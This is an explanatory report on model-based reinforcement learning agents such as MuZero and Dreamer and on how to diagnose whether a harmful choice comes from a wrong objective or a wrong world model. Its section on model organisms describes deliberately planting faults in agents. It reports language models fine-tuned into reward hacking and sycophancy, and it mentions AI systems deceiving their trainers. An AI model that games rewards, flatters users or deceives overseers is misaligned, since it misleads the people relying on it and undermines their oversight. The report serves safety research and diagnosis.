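# Building and diagnosing misaligned agents that plan with a learned world model

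## How agents that plan with a learned world model work

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns from experience to predict how its surroundings respond to its actions, and uses those predictions to choose or train its behaviour. The part of the agent that makes the predictions is called its world model. MuZero and Dreamer, both developed largely at Google DeepMind, are well-known examples of such agents.

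When an agent that plans with a learned world model does harm, its builders need to find out which part of it failed. The agent may have predicted the harmful outcome correctly and scored it as good, which is a fault in its learned objective, or it may score outcomes sensibly but have predicted the wrong one, which is a fault in its world model. No published study appears to have built two agents that misbehave in the same way and differ only in which of these faults they have, so nobody has yet tested a diagnostic method on such a pair. Many of the pieces needed for that test do exist, including agents that plan with a learned world model.

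A warehouse robot carrying a parcel to a shelf is enough to introduce the vocabulary. The state is everything about the situation that bears on what happens next: where the robot stands, whether it holds the parcel, whether the floor is wet. At each step the robot takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the robot receives a number, the reward. Suppose a delivery earns +1, a broken parcel −1, and any other step 0. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Rewards that come later count for less, because the agent multiplies a reward *t* steps ahead by γ^*t*, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The value of a state is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows a policy π. In the notation of He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, this is

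$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_{t}\,\Big|\,\pi,\ s_0=s\right].$$

In this example, γ is 0.9 and the robot can take two routes. On the long route, it reaches the shelf on the fourth step, so the route is worth 0.9³, or 0.729. On the short route, it slips on a wet patch on the second step and breaks the parcel, so the route is worth −0.9, and a good policy would have the robot take the long route.

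Suppose the robot takes the short route. One possible cause is an objective error, in which the world model predicts the fall correctly but the learned reward is +1 whenever the gripper is empty, regardless of how the parcel left it. The predicted return of the short route is then 0.9. Another possible cause is a model error, in which the learned reward is sound but the world model predicts a dry floor and a delivery on the second step, which also gives 0.9. In both cases the robot chooses 0.9 over 0.729 and breaks the parcel, and a video of the accident looks the same. The two errors need different repairs, since correcting the reward does not fix a world model that mispredicts wet floors.

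### One decision in MuZero

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, which plays board games by searching ahead with the true rules. MuZero does not have the rules, so it learns three functions to replace them and uses all three in every decision.

The representation function *h* encodes what the agent has observed so far into a latent state, an array of numbers that summarises the situation: *z*⁰ = *h*(*o*₁, …, *o*ₜ). For Atari video games, the input is the last 32 screen frames and the last 32 actions, because an action in those games does not always visibly change the screen. The dynamics function *g* takes a latent state and an imagined action and returns the next latent state and a predicted immediate reward: (*z*ᵏ, *r*ᵏ) = *g*(*z*ᵏ⁻¹, *a*ᵏ). Applying *g* repeatedly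 "unrolls" an imagined future. At each latent state, the prediction function *f* returns a policy prior and a value: (*p*ᵏ, *v*ᵏ) = *f*(*z*ᵏ). The policy prior *p*ᵏ is the network's guess at good actions. The value *v*ᵏ comes from the value head and is a prediction of the sum of all rewards still to come. The output that predicts *r*ᵏ is called the reward head. It belongs to *g* in MuZero's design, but anyone diagnosing the agent has to treat it separately from the prediction of the next latent state.

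With these outputs MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, a method that grows a tree of imagined futures a little at a time. The root of the tree is *z*⁰ and each branch is an imagined action. For each branch the search stores a visit count *N*, a mean return *Q* and the policy prior *P*. One simulation starts at the root and walks down the tree, at each node taking the action *a* that maximises

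$$\bar Q(z,a)+P(z,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)}\left(c_1+\log\frac{\sum_b N(z,b)+c_2+1}{c_2}\right),$$

with *c*₁ = 1.25 and *c*₂ = 19,652. The first term is the mean return found so far, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 using the lowest and highest values in the tree. The second is a bonus, large for actions that the policy prior favours and the search has rarely tried. When the walk reaches an action with no node behind it, the search calls *g* and *f* once, adds the new node, and passes an estimate of the return back up the path. Seen from the root, a path of *l* steps has the estimate

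$$G=r^{1}+\gamma r^{2}+\dots+\gamma^{l-1}r^{l}+\gamma^{l}v^{l}.$$

Every quantity in that sum except γ is a prediction, so errors in the predicted rewards, values or latent states can raise the sum.

Some invented numbers for the robot show how the terms trade off. Suppose ten simulations have passed through the root, seven along the long route and three along the short one. The policy prior is 0.7 for the long route and 0.3 for the short one, and the mean returns are 0.729 and 0.9. The extreme values in the tree are 0 and 1, so rescaling changes nothing. The bonus is then about 0.35 for the long route and 0.30 for the short one, which brings the totals to 1.08 and 1.20. The next simulation therefore takes the short route across the wet patch, even though the policy prior favors the long one. The arithmetic at the root is the same whether the 0.9 came from an objective error or a model error.

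MuZero repeats this 800 times per move in board games and 50 times in Atari. It then chooses an action at the root with probability proportional to *N*^(1/*T*), where *N* is the action's visit count and *T* is a temperature. If 40 of 50 visits went to the short route, the robot takes it 80% of the time at *T* = 1 and more than 99% of the time at *T* = 0.25, the setting that Schrittwieser and colleagues used late in Atari training. The environment returns a new observation, and the search starts again from there.

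MuZero rules out illegal actions only at the root of its search. Below the root, nothing checks the imagined moves against the real environment, and the search can continue past the end of a game, where the network should have learned to predict an unchanging value. The policy prior also strongly influences which action the agent chooses. With a single simulation, the agent follows its policy network, and Schrittwieser and colleagues found that a fully trained Atari agent still played well that way. A bad action may therefore come almost entirely from the policy prior, which makes the prior a third place to look for a fault in a MuZero agent.

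Training starts from a recorded stretch of real play. MuZero encodes the first observation, unrolls *g* along the actions that the agent really took, for *K* = 5 steps, and compares each step's outputs with targets:

$$\ell_t(\theta)=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\ell^{r}(u_{t+k},r_t^{k})+\ell^{v}(y_{t+k},v_t^{k})+\ell^{p}(\pi_{t+k},p_t^{k})\Big]+c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^{2}.$$

The reward loss compares the predicted reward with the reward *u* that the environment gave. The value loss compares the predicted value with a target *y*. In board games, *y* is the final result. In Atari, it is the discounted sum of the next *n* real rewards plus the search's value estimate for the state *n* steps later. The policy loss trains the policy network to match π, the distribution of visits that the search produced. The last term only keeps the network's weights small.

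No term in MuZero's loss compares the predicted latent state with the next real observation. Schrittwieser and colleagues left the latent states free to represent whatever helps predict rewards, values and policies, so a standard MuZero agent can't produce a picture of the floor it expects. This aim is related to value equivalence, which a model has if it gives correct values, whether or not it predicts observations. The losses train *h*, *g* and *f* together, end to end, so a false reward label can change the latent state and the dynamics as well as the reward head. This is a problem for an experimenter who wants to introduce only one fault.

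### Dreamer: training inside the model

MuZero uses its world model both to act and to produce better training targets, while Dreamer uses its model only for training. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) is the standard account of Dreamer's current design, the third generation of the algorithm.

Its latent state has two parts. A recurrent network carries a memory *h*ₜ forward from the previous latent state and action, and an encoder combines that memory with the new observation *x*ₜ to produce a random code *z*ₜ. A dynamics predictor learns to guess *z*ₜ from *h*ₜ alone, before the observation arrives. This is what allows Dreamer to imagine: with no observations coming in, it feeds its own guesses back into the recurrent network. From *h*ₜ and *z*ₜ together, further outputs predict the reward, reconstruct the observation,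 and estimate whether the episode goes on. The training loss again has three parts,

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}+0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}\big)\right].$$

The prediction loss measures errors in reconstructing the observation and in predicting the reward and whether the episode continues. The dynamics loss trains the dynamics predictor to match the code that the encoder produces once it has the observation. The representation loss, which has a tenth of the dynamics loss's weight, pulls the encoder towards codes that are easier to predict.

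In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, the preprint of the same work, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) stopped either the reward and value signals or the reconstruction signal from shaping the latent state. Across 14 tasks, they found that performance depended mostly on reconstruction. The reconstruction signal also encourages Dreamer's latent state to keep track of a wet floor even if wetness has never affected a reward, an incentive missing from MuZero's training. The decoder can also turn imagined states back into images. Given five frames of a maze or a walking robot and the actions that followed, the model in the *Nature* paper predicted the next 45 frames. An investigator can look at such a prediction, but the decoder is another trained network and can itself be wrong.

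Behaviour comes from two more networks, an actor (the policy) and a critic (the value head). Dreamer takes states from stored experience and lets the world model and the actor continue them in imagination, up to a horizon of 16 steps. The reward head scores each imagined step. The critic learns to predict a return that Hafner and colleagues define backwards from the end of the imagined trajectory:

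$$R^{\lambda}_t=r_t+\gamma c_t\big((1-\lambda)v_t+\lambda R^{\lambda}_{t+1}\big),\qquad R^{\lambda}_T=v_T.$$

Here *c*ₜ indicates whether the episode continues, *v*ₜ is the critic's estimate, γ is 0.997, and λ sets how much the target relies on later imagined rewards rather than on the critic's estimates. The actor is then trained to favour actions whose return exceeded the critic's estimate over those whose return fell short, with a small bonus for keeping its choices varied. The critic also trains on stored real trajectories, with a weight of 0.3 compared with 1 for imagined ones, so real rewards may correct errors it learned from imagined trajectories.

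Standard Dreamer does not search when it acts. It encodes the observation, updates its memory and samples an action from the actor. The world model's predictions affect its choice of route only through training. If the model predicted a dry floor during training, the actor has already learned to cross the patch, and the critic has learned to give the patch a high value. This is an inherited value error, which looks like a fault in the objective but arises only because the critic learned from a wrong world model's predictions. Replacing the dynamics predictor in the finished agent would not change its next action, because the actor does not use the predictor's output, whereas correcting the dynamics function in MuZero could change the next move.

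The third-generation Dreamer agent also needs little enough hardware for small experiments. Hafner and colleagues trained each agent on one Nvidia A100 graphics processor and used the same hyperparameters for more than 150 tasks. One task was collecting diamonds in the video game Minecraft. As far as they knew, Dreamer was the first algorithm to do this from scratch without human data.

Its successor, Dreamer 4, is much larger. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) replaced the recurrent network with a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, and divided training into phases. The world model first learns from 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play. The policy and reward heads then learn from the same recordings, which are annotated with game events. In the last phase, the policy head and a new value head train on imagined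 play while the transformer stays frozen. The agent first plays the real game during evaluation, where it obtained diamonds in 0.7% of 60-minute episodes and an iron pickaxe in 29%. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), since updated to cover Dreamer 4, the main differences from earlier versions are the more powerful world model and its training on varied human data. Sampling from this model is slower.

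Several design choices in Dreamer 4 affect how well the objective and the world model stay separate. Information flows from the rest of the transformer to the part that receives the task, but not back, so the current task cannot directly affect the model's predictions. Hafner and colleagues filled half of the training mixture with successful play for learning rewards and behaviour, but they trained the dynamics only on the other half, which was sampled uniformly, "to avoid optimistic generations". A world model trained mostly on successes may predict success where none would follow, and an experimenter could produce this error on purpose through the choice of data. Because the transformer is frozen in the last phase of training, an experimenter could also, in principle, corrupt the rewards in that phase without changing the world model.

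A person playing inside Dreamer 4's world model could complete 14 of 16 building and crafting tasks, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. The model still makes ordinary mistakes, such as sometimes changing items in the player's inventory over time, and its memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds.

### Why plant a fault on purpose

The robot described earlier scores an empty gripper as a success. If every rewarded episode in its training ended with the parcel on the shelf, "the gripper is empty" and "the parcel has arrived" fitted the data equally well. On a wet floor, the gripper can be empty because the robot has dropped the parcel, and the robot heads efficiently for the spot where that will happen. This is goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in situations unlike those of training. A robot that spins helplessly on a wet floor has also failed to generalize,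 but this isn't goal misgeneralization because the robot isn't acting competently. A robot that crosses the wet floor because it has only encountered dry ones isn't an example either, since its goal is still delivery and only its prediction is wrong.

Both faults can grow out of the same gap in the training data, and an investigator who finds one that arose naturally usually has no independent record of which it was. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) notes that when misalignment occurs naturally, the ground truth is often unknown and confounding variables are hard to control. The paper addresses this with model organisms, which in AI research are systems deliberately given a known fault so that others can study it. Model organisms make it possible to check whether a diagnosis correctly places the fault in the objective or the world model. If the builders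 put the fault in the reward head and checked that it stayed there, a diagnosis that blames the world model is demonstrably wrong.

Africa and Mani credit the concept to Hubinger and colleagues, whose 2023 post *Model Organisms of Misalignment* proposed building such systems because there was almost no strong empirical evidence for the failures they worried about most, especially AI systems deceiving the people who train them. Africa and Mani use the concept more modestly, in a way closer to diagnosis. They fine-tuned open language models of 7 to 70 billion parameters into 108 organisms with four kinds of fault, including reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting gaps in the task's specification) and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). They then trained each organism further to give consistent answers, which generally reduced the reward hacking and increased the sycophancy. They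 would have had trouble seeing these opposite effects without knowing which fault each model had.

Attempts to plant a fault sometimes fail. Africa and Mani dropped the runs in which the first round of fine-tuning did not produce the misbehaviour, and abandoned another type of organism because they could not induce it reliably. Planted faults may also differ from natural ones. One reader, commenting under *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, thought organisms were a good place to start but was "somewhat skeptical" that they give strong evidence of how things will go in the wild, at least in their early stages. The same doubt applies equally to a robot whose builders mislabelled its rewards by hand. A method that finds that fault may miss one that arose in training without being planted, though there is little reason to trust a method to find natural faults if it misses even the planted one.

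Most published model organisms appear to be fine-tuned language models, as in Africa and Mani's study. They are a poor fit for this report's question because, as *Reinforcement Learning* points out, the policy and the world model are the same network when developers train a language model by reinforcement learning on its own generated text. MuZero and Dreamer have separate outputs for predicting what will happen, estimating its value and choosing an action, so an experimenter can at least try to damage one without damaging the others.

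## What separates a wrong objective from a wrong world model

An experimenter who wants to damage only an agent's objective, or only its world model, needs testable definitions of the two faults. The warehouse robot example can provide these, with new numbers and no discounting. The short route gives a reward of 10, but the parcel breaks on the way with probability 0.5, which subtracts 10. The long route is safe and gives 8. The short route's average reward is 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the robot should take the long one.

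Agent A correctly predicts a 0.5 probability of breakage, but its learned reward gives a broken parcel a penalty of 0, so the agent values the short route at 10 − 0.5 × 0 = 10. Agent B has the right penalty, 10, but its world model gives breakage a probability of 0, so the agent also values the short route at 10 − 0 × 10 = 10. Both agents compare 10 with 8 and take the short route.

Agent A has an objective error, meaning that its learned reward or value ranks outcomes wrongly even when the agent predicts them correctly. Agent B has a model error, meaning that it wrongly predicts what an action leads to. An experimenter can check for either fault by replacing one of the agent's numbers with the true one and recomputing the choice. The entries below give the resulting value of the short route and the route the agent then takes.

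| | Own numbers | True probability, own cost | Own probability, true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10, short | 10, short | 5, long |
| Agent B | 10, short | 5, long | 10, short |

Smaller errors can also change an agent's choice. If the agent puts the probability of breakage at *p* and the cost at *c*, it takes the short route whenever *pc* is below 2. If it has the true probability, a wrong cost changes its choice only when that cost is below 4. If it has the true cost, a wrong probability does so only when that probability is below 0.2. The agent can also have both numbers wrong. Because its choice depends only on *pc*, its rewards are hard to infer from its behaviour.

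Two other faults can look like these. One is a perception error, in which the agent takes the wet floor for a dry one. Its world model may correctly predict that dry floors are safe, and its reward may be sound, but it crosses the patch just as agent B does. The fault lies in MuZero's representation function or Dreamer's encoder. An experimenter can tell the two cases apart by starting the prediction from a latent state that registers the water. Agent B still predicts a safe crossing, while the agent with poor perception predicts a breakage half the time. With MuZero, the experimenter would have to take this latent state from another observation that the agent encodes properly, because its numbers have no fixed meaning and nobody can write it by hand.

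An agent may also take the short route because it searches too little. Its predictions and scores are right, but the search stops before they outweigh a policy prior that favours that route. Such an agent should switch to the long route if it runs more simulations, whereas agents A and B will not, because they will still be comparing 10 with 8. Running more simulations is a weaker test where extra search has little effect. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that a trained MuZero's Atari scores rose only slightly with more simulations and levelled off at around 100, perhaps because the model was less accurate in Atari than in Go. Dreamer does not search when it acts, so the nearest equivalent is an actor that has not yet learned to prefer what the critic scores highly.

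### Values learned from a wrong model

Suppose agent B is a Dreamer agent. None of its imagined trips ends in a breakage, and its reward head scores each trip correctly, so its critic learns that the short route is worth 10. If an investigator then corrects the world model, the critic still returns 10. This is an inherited value error, but it looks like an objective error. The investigator can distinguish the two by retraining the critic inside the corrected model without changing the reward head. Agent B's value would fall to 5, but agent A's would come out at 10 again because its reward head still ignores breakage.

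Training on stored real trips, with their weight of 0.3, may not be enough to correct the critic. Suppose imagined trips give a target of 10, stored trips give 5, and both are equally common. The weighted average is (10 + 0.3 × 5)/1.3, or about 8.8, which is still higher than the value of the long route. The actual correction may be weaker, because Hafner and colleagues also use imagined returns to fill in the values along the stored trips. The actor learns only from imagined trajectories, so even if the critic were right, the actor would still be trained on a return of 10 for the short route.

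MuZero's value head depends much less on imagined steps than Dreamer's does. In Atari, its target combines ten real rewards with the search's value estimate for what follows. If the robot finishes its trip within ten steps, the target consists only of real rewards and averages 5. On longer tasks, a model error can enter through the search's estimate, and discounting reduces it by only about 3%, since 0.997¹⁰ is about 0.97. In board games, the target contains no predictions. Schrittwieser and colleagues also describe MuZero Reanalyze, a variant that learns repeatedly from old games. Its target uses five real rewards and replaces the search value with the output of a recent copy of the value network, which keeps imagined steps out of the target. Experimenters studying inherited value errors will therefore find them more easily in Dreamer.

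*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) measured errors of this kind by comparing critics' estimates with the returns agents obtained. When agents learned from a fixed dataset and could not correct themselves by acting, their critics' estimates were markedly higher than their returns. One such agent, which had to make a simulated four-legged robot run using camera images, seemed less affected by its inflated values, so a wrong value need not lead to bad behaviour. Some of this overestimation would probably remain with a perfect world model, because a critic that learns partly from its own estimates is biased anyway.

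Model errors can also make an agent too cautious. *Dreamer-SAC* (2026), which describes a driving agent based on Dreamer, compared 512 recorded trajectories with the world model's predictions from the same starting states and actions. Errors in predicted reward grew with the number of imagined steps, and the model predicted extreme penalties more often than they occurred. The paper concludes that the model overestimated collisions and departures from the road, which is agent B's error in the opposite direction. However, a predicted reward depends on both the predicted latent state and the reward head. A reward head that scored ordinary driving too harshly could produce the same excess of penalties, so this comparison alone cannot show whether the fault is in the predicted states or the reward head.

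Model errors can reach the value head through imagined states as well as imagined rewards. Dyna agents, an older family that treats simulated steps like real experience, update the value of an action in state *s* towards *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), where *s*′ is the next state that the model predicts. If the model predicts a state that cannot occur, such as a robot halfway through a wall, no real visit ever corrects that state's value, and the update carries an arbitrary number into the value of a real state. *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2020) proposed that such "hallucinated" values explain some failures of Dyna agents.

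Aminmansour and colleagues compared four variants of Dyna, three of which update real states towards simulated ones. The fourth simulates backwards from real states and always takes its final value estimate from a state the agent has visited. With an imperfect model, the first three failed in an environment designed for the test while the fourth did not, and the same pattern appeared in three standard benchmarks. This supports the hypothesis, although they note that the fourth variant may also benefit from passing credit back over several steps at once. For diagnosis, the hypothesis means that a value can be wrong because of the world model even if every imagined reward is correct.

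### When a wrong model reverses a choice

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives parallel definitions of what goes wrong in agents A and B. Write *J*(π; *R*, *T*) for the expected discounted return of policy π under a reward function *R* and a transition model *T*, which gives the probability of each next state. Let *R* and *T* be the true ones. A second reward function *R*′ makes reward hacking possible if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

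$$J(\pi;R,T)>J(\pi';R,T)\quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi';R',T)>J(\pi;R',T).$$

A second transition model *T*′ makes model exploitation possible if there are two policies such that

$$J(\pi;R,T)>J(\pi';R,T)\quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi';R,T')>J(\pi;R,T').$$

In the robot's case, π is the long route and π′ is the short one. Their true values are 8 and 5, but both agents assign them 8 and 10, which reverses the order. The definition of reward hacking, from a 2022 paper by Skalse and colleagues, is more abstract than the everyday sense of exploiting gaps in a specification, because it concerns how two reward functions rank policies, whether or not any agent acts on the difference.

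The paper's main theorem is that imperfect models are almost always exploitable if the set of policies is rich enough. It assumes finitely many states and actions, at least two actions, and that every state is reachable. The set of policies must contain an open subset, which means roughly that it includes some policy that gives every action a positive probability, and every policy close enough to that one. Some policies must be better than others under each model, and the two models must not give the same ranking. Then there are always two policies that the models rank in opposite orders. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not prevent such reversals.

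The main idea of the proof is to treat each policy as a point on a map and its value under each model as a height, so that the two models form two landscapes over the same map. If the directions of steepest ascent differ anywhere, some small step goes up in one landscape and down in the other, so the models rank the policies at the start and end of that step in opposite orders. If the directions agree everywhere, the models rank all policies alike. This second claim is harder to prove, and its proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities.

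The theorem is narrower than the paper's title might suggest. A model can get many probabilities wrong and remain unexploitable, as long as it preserves the ranking of policies. The theorem rules out a model that fails to distinguish some policies but never puts two in the wrong order. It does not establish how large a reversal will be, or whether training will produce either of the reversed policies.

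A relaxed definition deals with the size of reversals. Two models are ε-exploitable if they disagree about a pair of policies and each prefers its own choice by more than ε. In truth, the long route is better by 3, while agent B's model prefers the short one by 2, so the robot's case is ε-exploitable for any ε below 2. Let δ be the model error, measured as the largest difference in the probability that the two models give to any event after any single action. For agent B it is 0.5. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no ε-exploitation is possible as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) does not exceed

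$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

With a tolerance ε of 1 and a model error δ of 0.01, the safe horizon is (2 + √400)/2 = 11 steps. For an effective horizon of *h* steps, the two models' values for the same policy can differ by at most *h* − *h*/(1 + (*h* − 1)δ), which is 11 − 11/1.1 = 1 at *h* = 11. If one policy's value were more than 1 above another's under one model and more than 1 below it under the other, the models' differences in value for the two policies would add up to more than 2, which is impossible if each is at most 1.

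The guarantee is hard to use for agents like Dreamer and MuZero. With a discount factor of 0.997, as in Dreamer and in MuZero's Atari experiments, the effective horizon is about 333 steps. A tolerance of 1 then requires a model error of no more than about 0.000009. Even a tolerance of 33, a tenth of the largest possible return, requires an error of no more than about 0.0003. A single badly predicted transition, however rare, is enough to exceed these limits. Shortening the imagined trajectories would not help by itself, because the value head still accounts for rewards beyond them. The bound is tight for the worst pair of models, so a particular model may stay within the tolerance even if its error is much larger. Nobody can compute δ directly for MuZero, because its model does not predict states of the environment. The tolerance also scales with the range of rewards. If rewards ran from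 −10 to 10, a tolerance of 1 in the formula would correspond to 20 points, and agent B's mistake would go undetected.

### Why the two faults are not symmetrical

Whenever a model error reverses the ranking of two policies, some wrong reward under the true dynamics reverses it too. Let *F*(*s*, *a*) be the expected discounted number of times a policy takes action *a* in state *s*. The policy's return is the sum of *R*(*s*, *a*)*F*(*s*, *a*) over all states and actions. Suppose π′ has a higher return than π under the wrong model. The new reward is *R*′ = *F*′ − *F*, where *F*′ and *F* are the counts for π′ and π under the true dynamics. Under this reward, π′ beats π by the sum of (*F*′ − *F*)², which is positive.

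Suppose the robot's two routes differ in only three ways: the short route always crosses a wet patch, a parcel breaks there half the time, and the long route goes through a corridor. The constructed reward gives 1 for crossing the patch, 0.5 for a breakage and −1 for the corridor. The expected reward is 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 for the short route and −1 for the long route, so an agent with this reward takes the short route even though it predicts every outcome correctly. This reward is stranger than agent A's because it gives the robot points for breaking parcels. The proof shows that a matching wrong reward exists, but not that an agent would plausibly learn it.

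A wrong world model can't always reproduce the effect of a wrong objective. Suppose the true reward is 1 for turning left and 0 for turning right, wherever the robot is, and a wrong reward reverses these values. One policy always turns left and the other always turns right. Their discounted returns are 1/(1 − γ) and 0 under the true reward, and the wrong reward swaps them. No wrong world model can swap them, because neither the rewards nor the policies depend on the state. Even a robot with a completely wrong map of the warehouse would correctly predict that always turning left gives the higher return. The example, adapted from *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, needs policies that ignore the state. If the robot could turn left in one room and right in another, its return would depend on which room it ended up in, so a wrong map could change the predicted return.

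*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also describes a task in which policies respond to the state but no model error can change their ranking. One policy earns 1 at every step wherever it is, another earns nothing, and a third always earns something in between. This suggests building a matched pair by starting from a model error known to change the agent's choice, then looking for a wrong reward that reproduces that change. The suggestion is reasoned from the theory, which only guarantees a match on the two policies in question, so the agents may still behave differently elsewhere.

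### Value equivalence blurs the line

The definitions so far treat rewards and transitions as separate things that an agent can get right or wrong. An agent that learns only what it needs for planning may not keep them apart. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use the word "model" for a reward function and a transition function together. They compare models by the update that each one makes to a value function *v* under a policy π:

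$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s)=\mathbb{E}\left[r(s,A)+\gamma v(S')\right].$$

Here *A* is the action that π chooses and *S*′ is the next state. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy and every function in those sets.

If we consider only the two routes and their total values, agents A and B are value equivalent because both value the short route at 10 and the long route at 8. Neither is value equivalent to the environment, but an agent with errors in both its objective and its world model could be. If it put the probability of breakage at 0.25 and the cost at 20, it would correctly value the short route at 5 and take the long one, which is the right choice. Correcting only the cost would change the short route's value to 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 7.5, and correcting only the probability would change it to 10 − 0.5 × 20 =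 0. The agent would still take the long route in both cases.

Grimm and colleagues prove that the class of equivalent models shrinks as one adds policies and functions, until only the true model is left. The same idea can separate agents A and B. Suppose an experimenter adds a function that gives −100 to any state with a broken parcel and 0 to every other state. Ignoring discounting, agent A's update for the short route becomes 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −40, while agent B's stays at 10 because its world model never reaches such a state. This difference would not appear under agent A's own values, which assign no penalty to a broken parcel.

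*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm et al., 2021) requires only that a model give each policy its correct value. It shows that if the values are right for every deterministic policy, the model can still produce an optimal policy, whatever it predicts about features that do not affect value, such as the background of an image. So some wrong predictions are not worth looking for. But which features affect value depends on the reward. If agent A's training rewards ignore breakage, an agent that learns only value-relevant features need not represent it. The error in its objective would then have caused a gap in its world model, and an experimenter who installed the correct reward head might find that the latent state contains no information about breakage. Dreamer is less exposed to this problem because it also learns to reconstruct its observations.

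The problem is worse in MuZero because its dynamics function is deterministic. It cannot simulate a broken parcel on half of its crossings and an intact one on the rest. If the observation does not reveal which will happen, MuZero can at best predict the average reward. The true average is 5, but both faulty agents predict 10. No output gives the probability of breakage or the penalty for it separately, so agents A and B could be the same network for this task.

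*Proper Value Equivalence* also shows that, in a simplified version of MuZero and under a mild smoothness assumption, reducing the training loss reduces an upper bound on the model's value error for the policy the agent follows. The result does not cover other policies. He et al. tested trained agents on two simple control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, and on the Atari game Breakout. They ran the learned model along sequences of actions and compared the total reward it predicted with the total in the real environment. The model was generally not accurate enough to evaluate policies, and its errors grew as a policy moved further from the one that had collected the data. The policy prior partly hides this weakness by steering the search towards actions for which the model is more accurate. An ordinary MuZero agent may therefore have model errors about action sequences it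 seldom takes, even if no one has deliberately introduced any.

### Whether the component labels can be trusted

These results strengthen an objection to the distinction. Programmers label parts of a network "world model" and "critic", but the labels do not determine what those parts learn. A critic that gives a wet patch a low value has in effect learned something about how often parcels break there. An actor's preferences may differ from the critic's scores because training never fully aligned the two. The world model can also learn information about value, especially in MuZero, where one combined loss trains every part. He et al. speculate that MuZero's model may mainly give the agent richer value and policy functions, rather than support planning that improves on its policy. If so, an investigator can infer little from the label "world model" about where the agent's values are.

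The objection is a good reason not to diagnose an agent from its architecture diagram. It is a weaker objection to a definition based on intervention, such as the one behind the table of agents A and B. Under that definition, the test is whether the agent would still choose wrongly if it had the correct consequences of each action. If it would, and more search does not help, the fault lies in how it scores or selects outcomes, whichever weights are responsible. If the correct consequences change its choice, the fault lies in its predictions. The names of the parts are then only guesses about where to intervene first. They are often reasonable ones, since the parts have different inputs, outputs and training targets, and an experimenter knows which weights belong to each.

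The reply assumes that an experimenter can supply the correct consequences in a form the rest of the agent can use. For Dreamer, this might mean carrying out the action in a simulator and encoding the real observation that follows. But if an agent's latent state omits breakage, even the right observation would not convey the right consequence. The intervention can also miss an inherited value error if the critic's old estimates stay in place, so the experimenter has to decide whether to retrain the critic before trusting the result. Dreamer's actor does not use predictions when it acts, so the test has to include retraining the actor as well.

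## Choosing an agent and environment, and measuring its ordinary errors

To give an agent the correct consequences of its actions, an experimenter has to know them. The environment should therefore be an exact simulator, a program that can save any state, restore it and simulate a different action from there. The robot can then take both the short route and the long route from the same spot, with the same water on the floor, which would be very hard to arrange in a real warehouse.

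The simulator should also count harm separately from the reward. If a broken parcel shows up only as a loss of 10 points, an experimenter who sets that penalty to 0 also loses the record of breakages. A counter that reads the parcel's state directly and isn't used in training will still record breakages however the reward changes.

The agent's latent states should be decodable, meaning that another network can turn them back into images or facts such as "the parcel is broken". Otherwise the experimenter sees only predicted rewards and values. Training should also take little enough compute to repeat with many random seeds, which set the network's starting weights and the agent's random choices. Agents that differ only in their seeds make different errors, so studying one agent reveals little about which errors are normal.

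### What speaks for MuZero, Dreamer and TD-MPC

Besides MuZero and Dreamer, an experimenter could use a planner such as TD-MPC2, which controls simulated robots through continuous actions like the forces on their joints. As Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe it, TD-MPC2 learns an encoder, a dynamics function, a reward head *R*, a value head *Q* and a policy network π. At each step it draws candidate action sequences, some at random and some from the policy network, imagines the latent states *z* that each leads to, and scores the sequence by

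$$V=\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^{t}R(z_t,a_t)+\gamma^{N}Q(z_N,\pi(z_N)),$$

with a horizon *N* of three steps. It uses the best candidates to draw new ones, repeats this several times, carries out one action and plans again.

A simulator and a harm counter work equally well with all three agents, but the agents suit different environments. He and colleagues chose deterministic environments to match MuZero's deterministic dynamics function. In a MuZero version of the warehouse, a parcel should break every time the robot crosses the wet patch at speed, not half the time. TD-MPC's usual model is also deterministic, but Dreamer's random codes can represent breakages that happen on only some crossings.

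Dreamer's predictions are the easiest to turn into pictures, because its ordinary training includes a decoder. MuZero has no decoder, but Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) added one in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, with little effect on how well the agent played. TD-MPC2 has no decoder either, but it learns to predict the encoding of the next real observation, so an experimenter can check a prediction by comparing it with that encoding.

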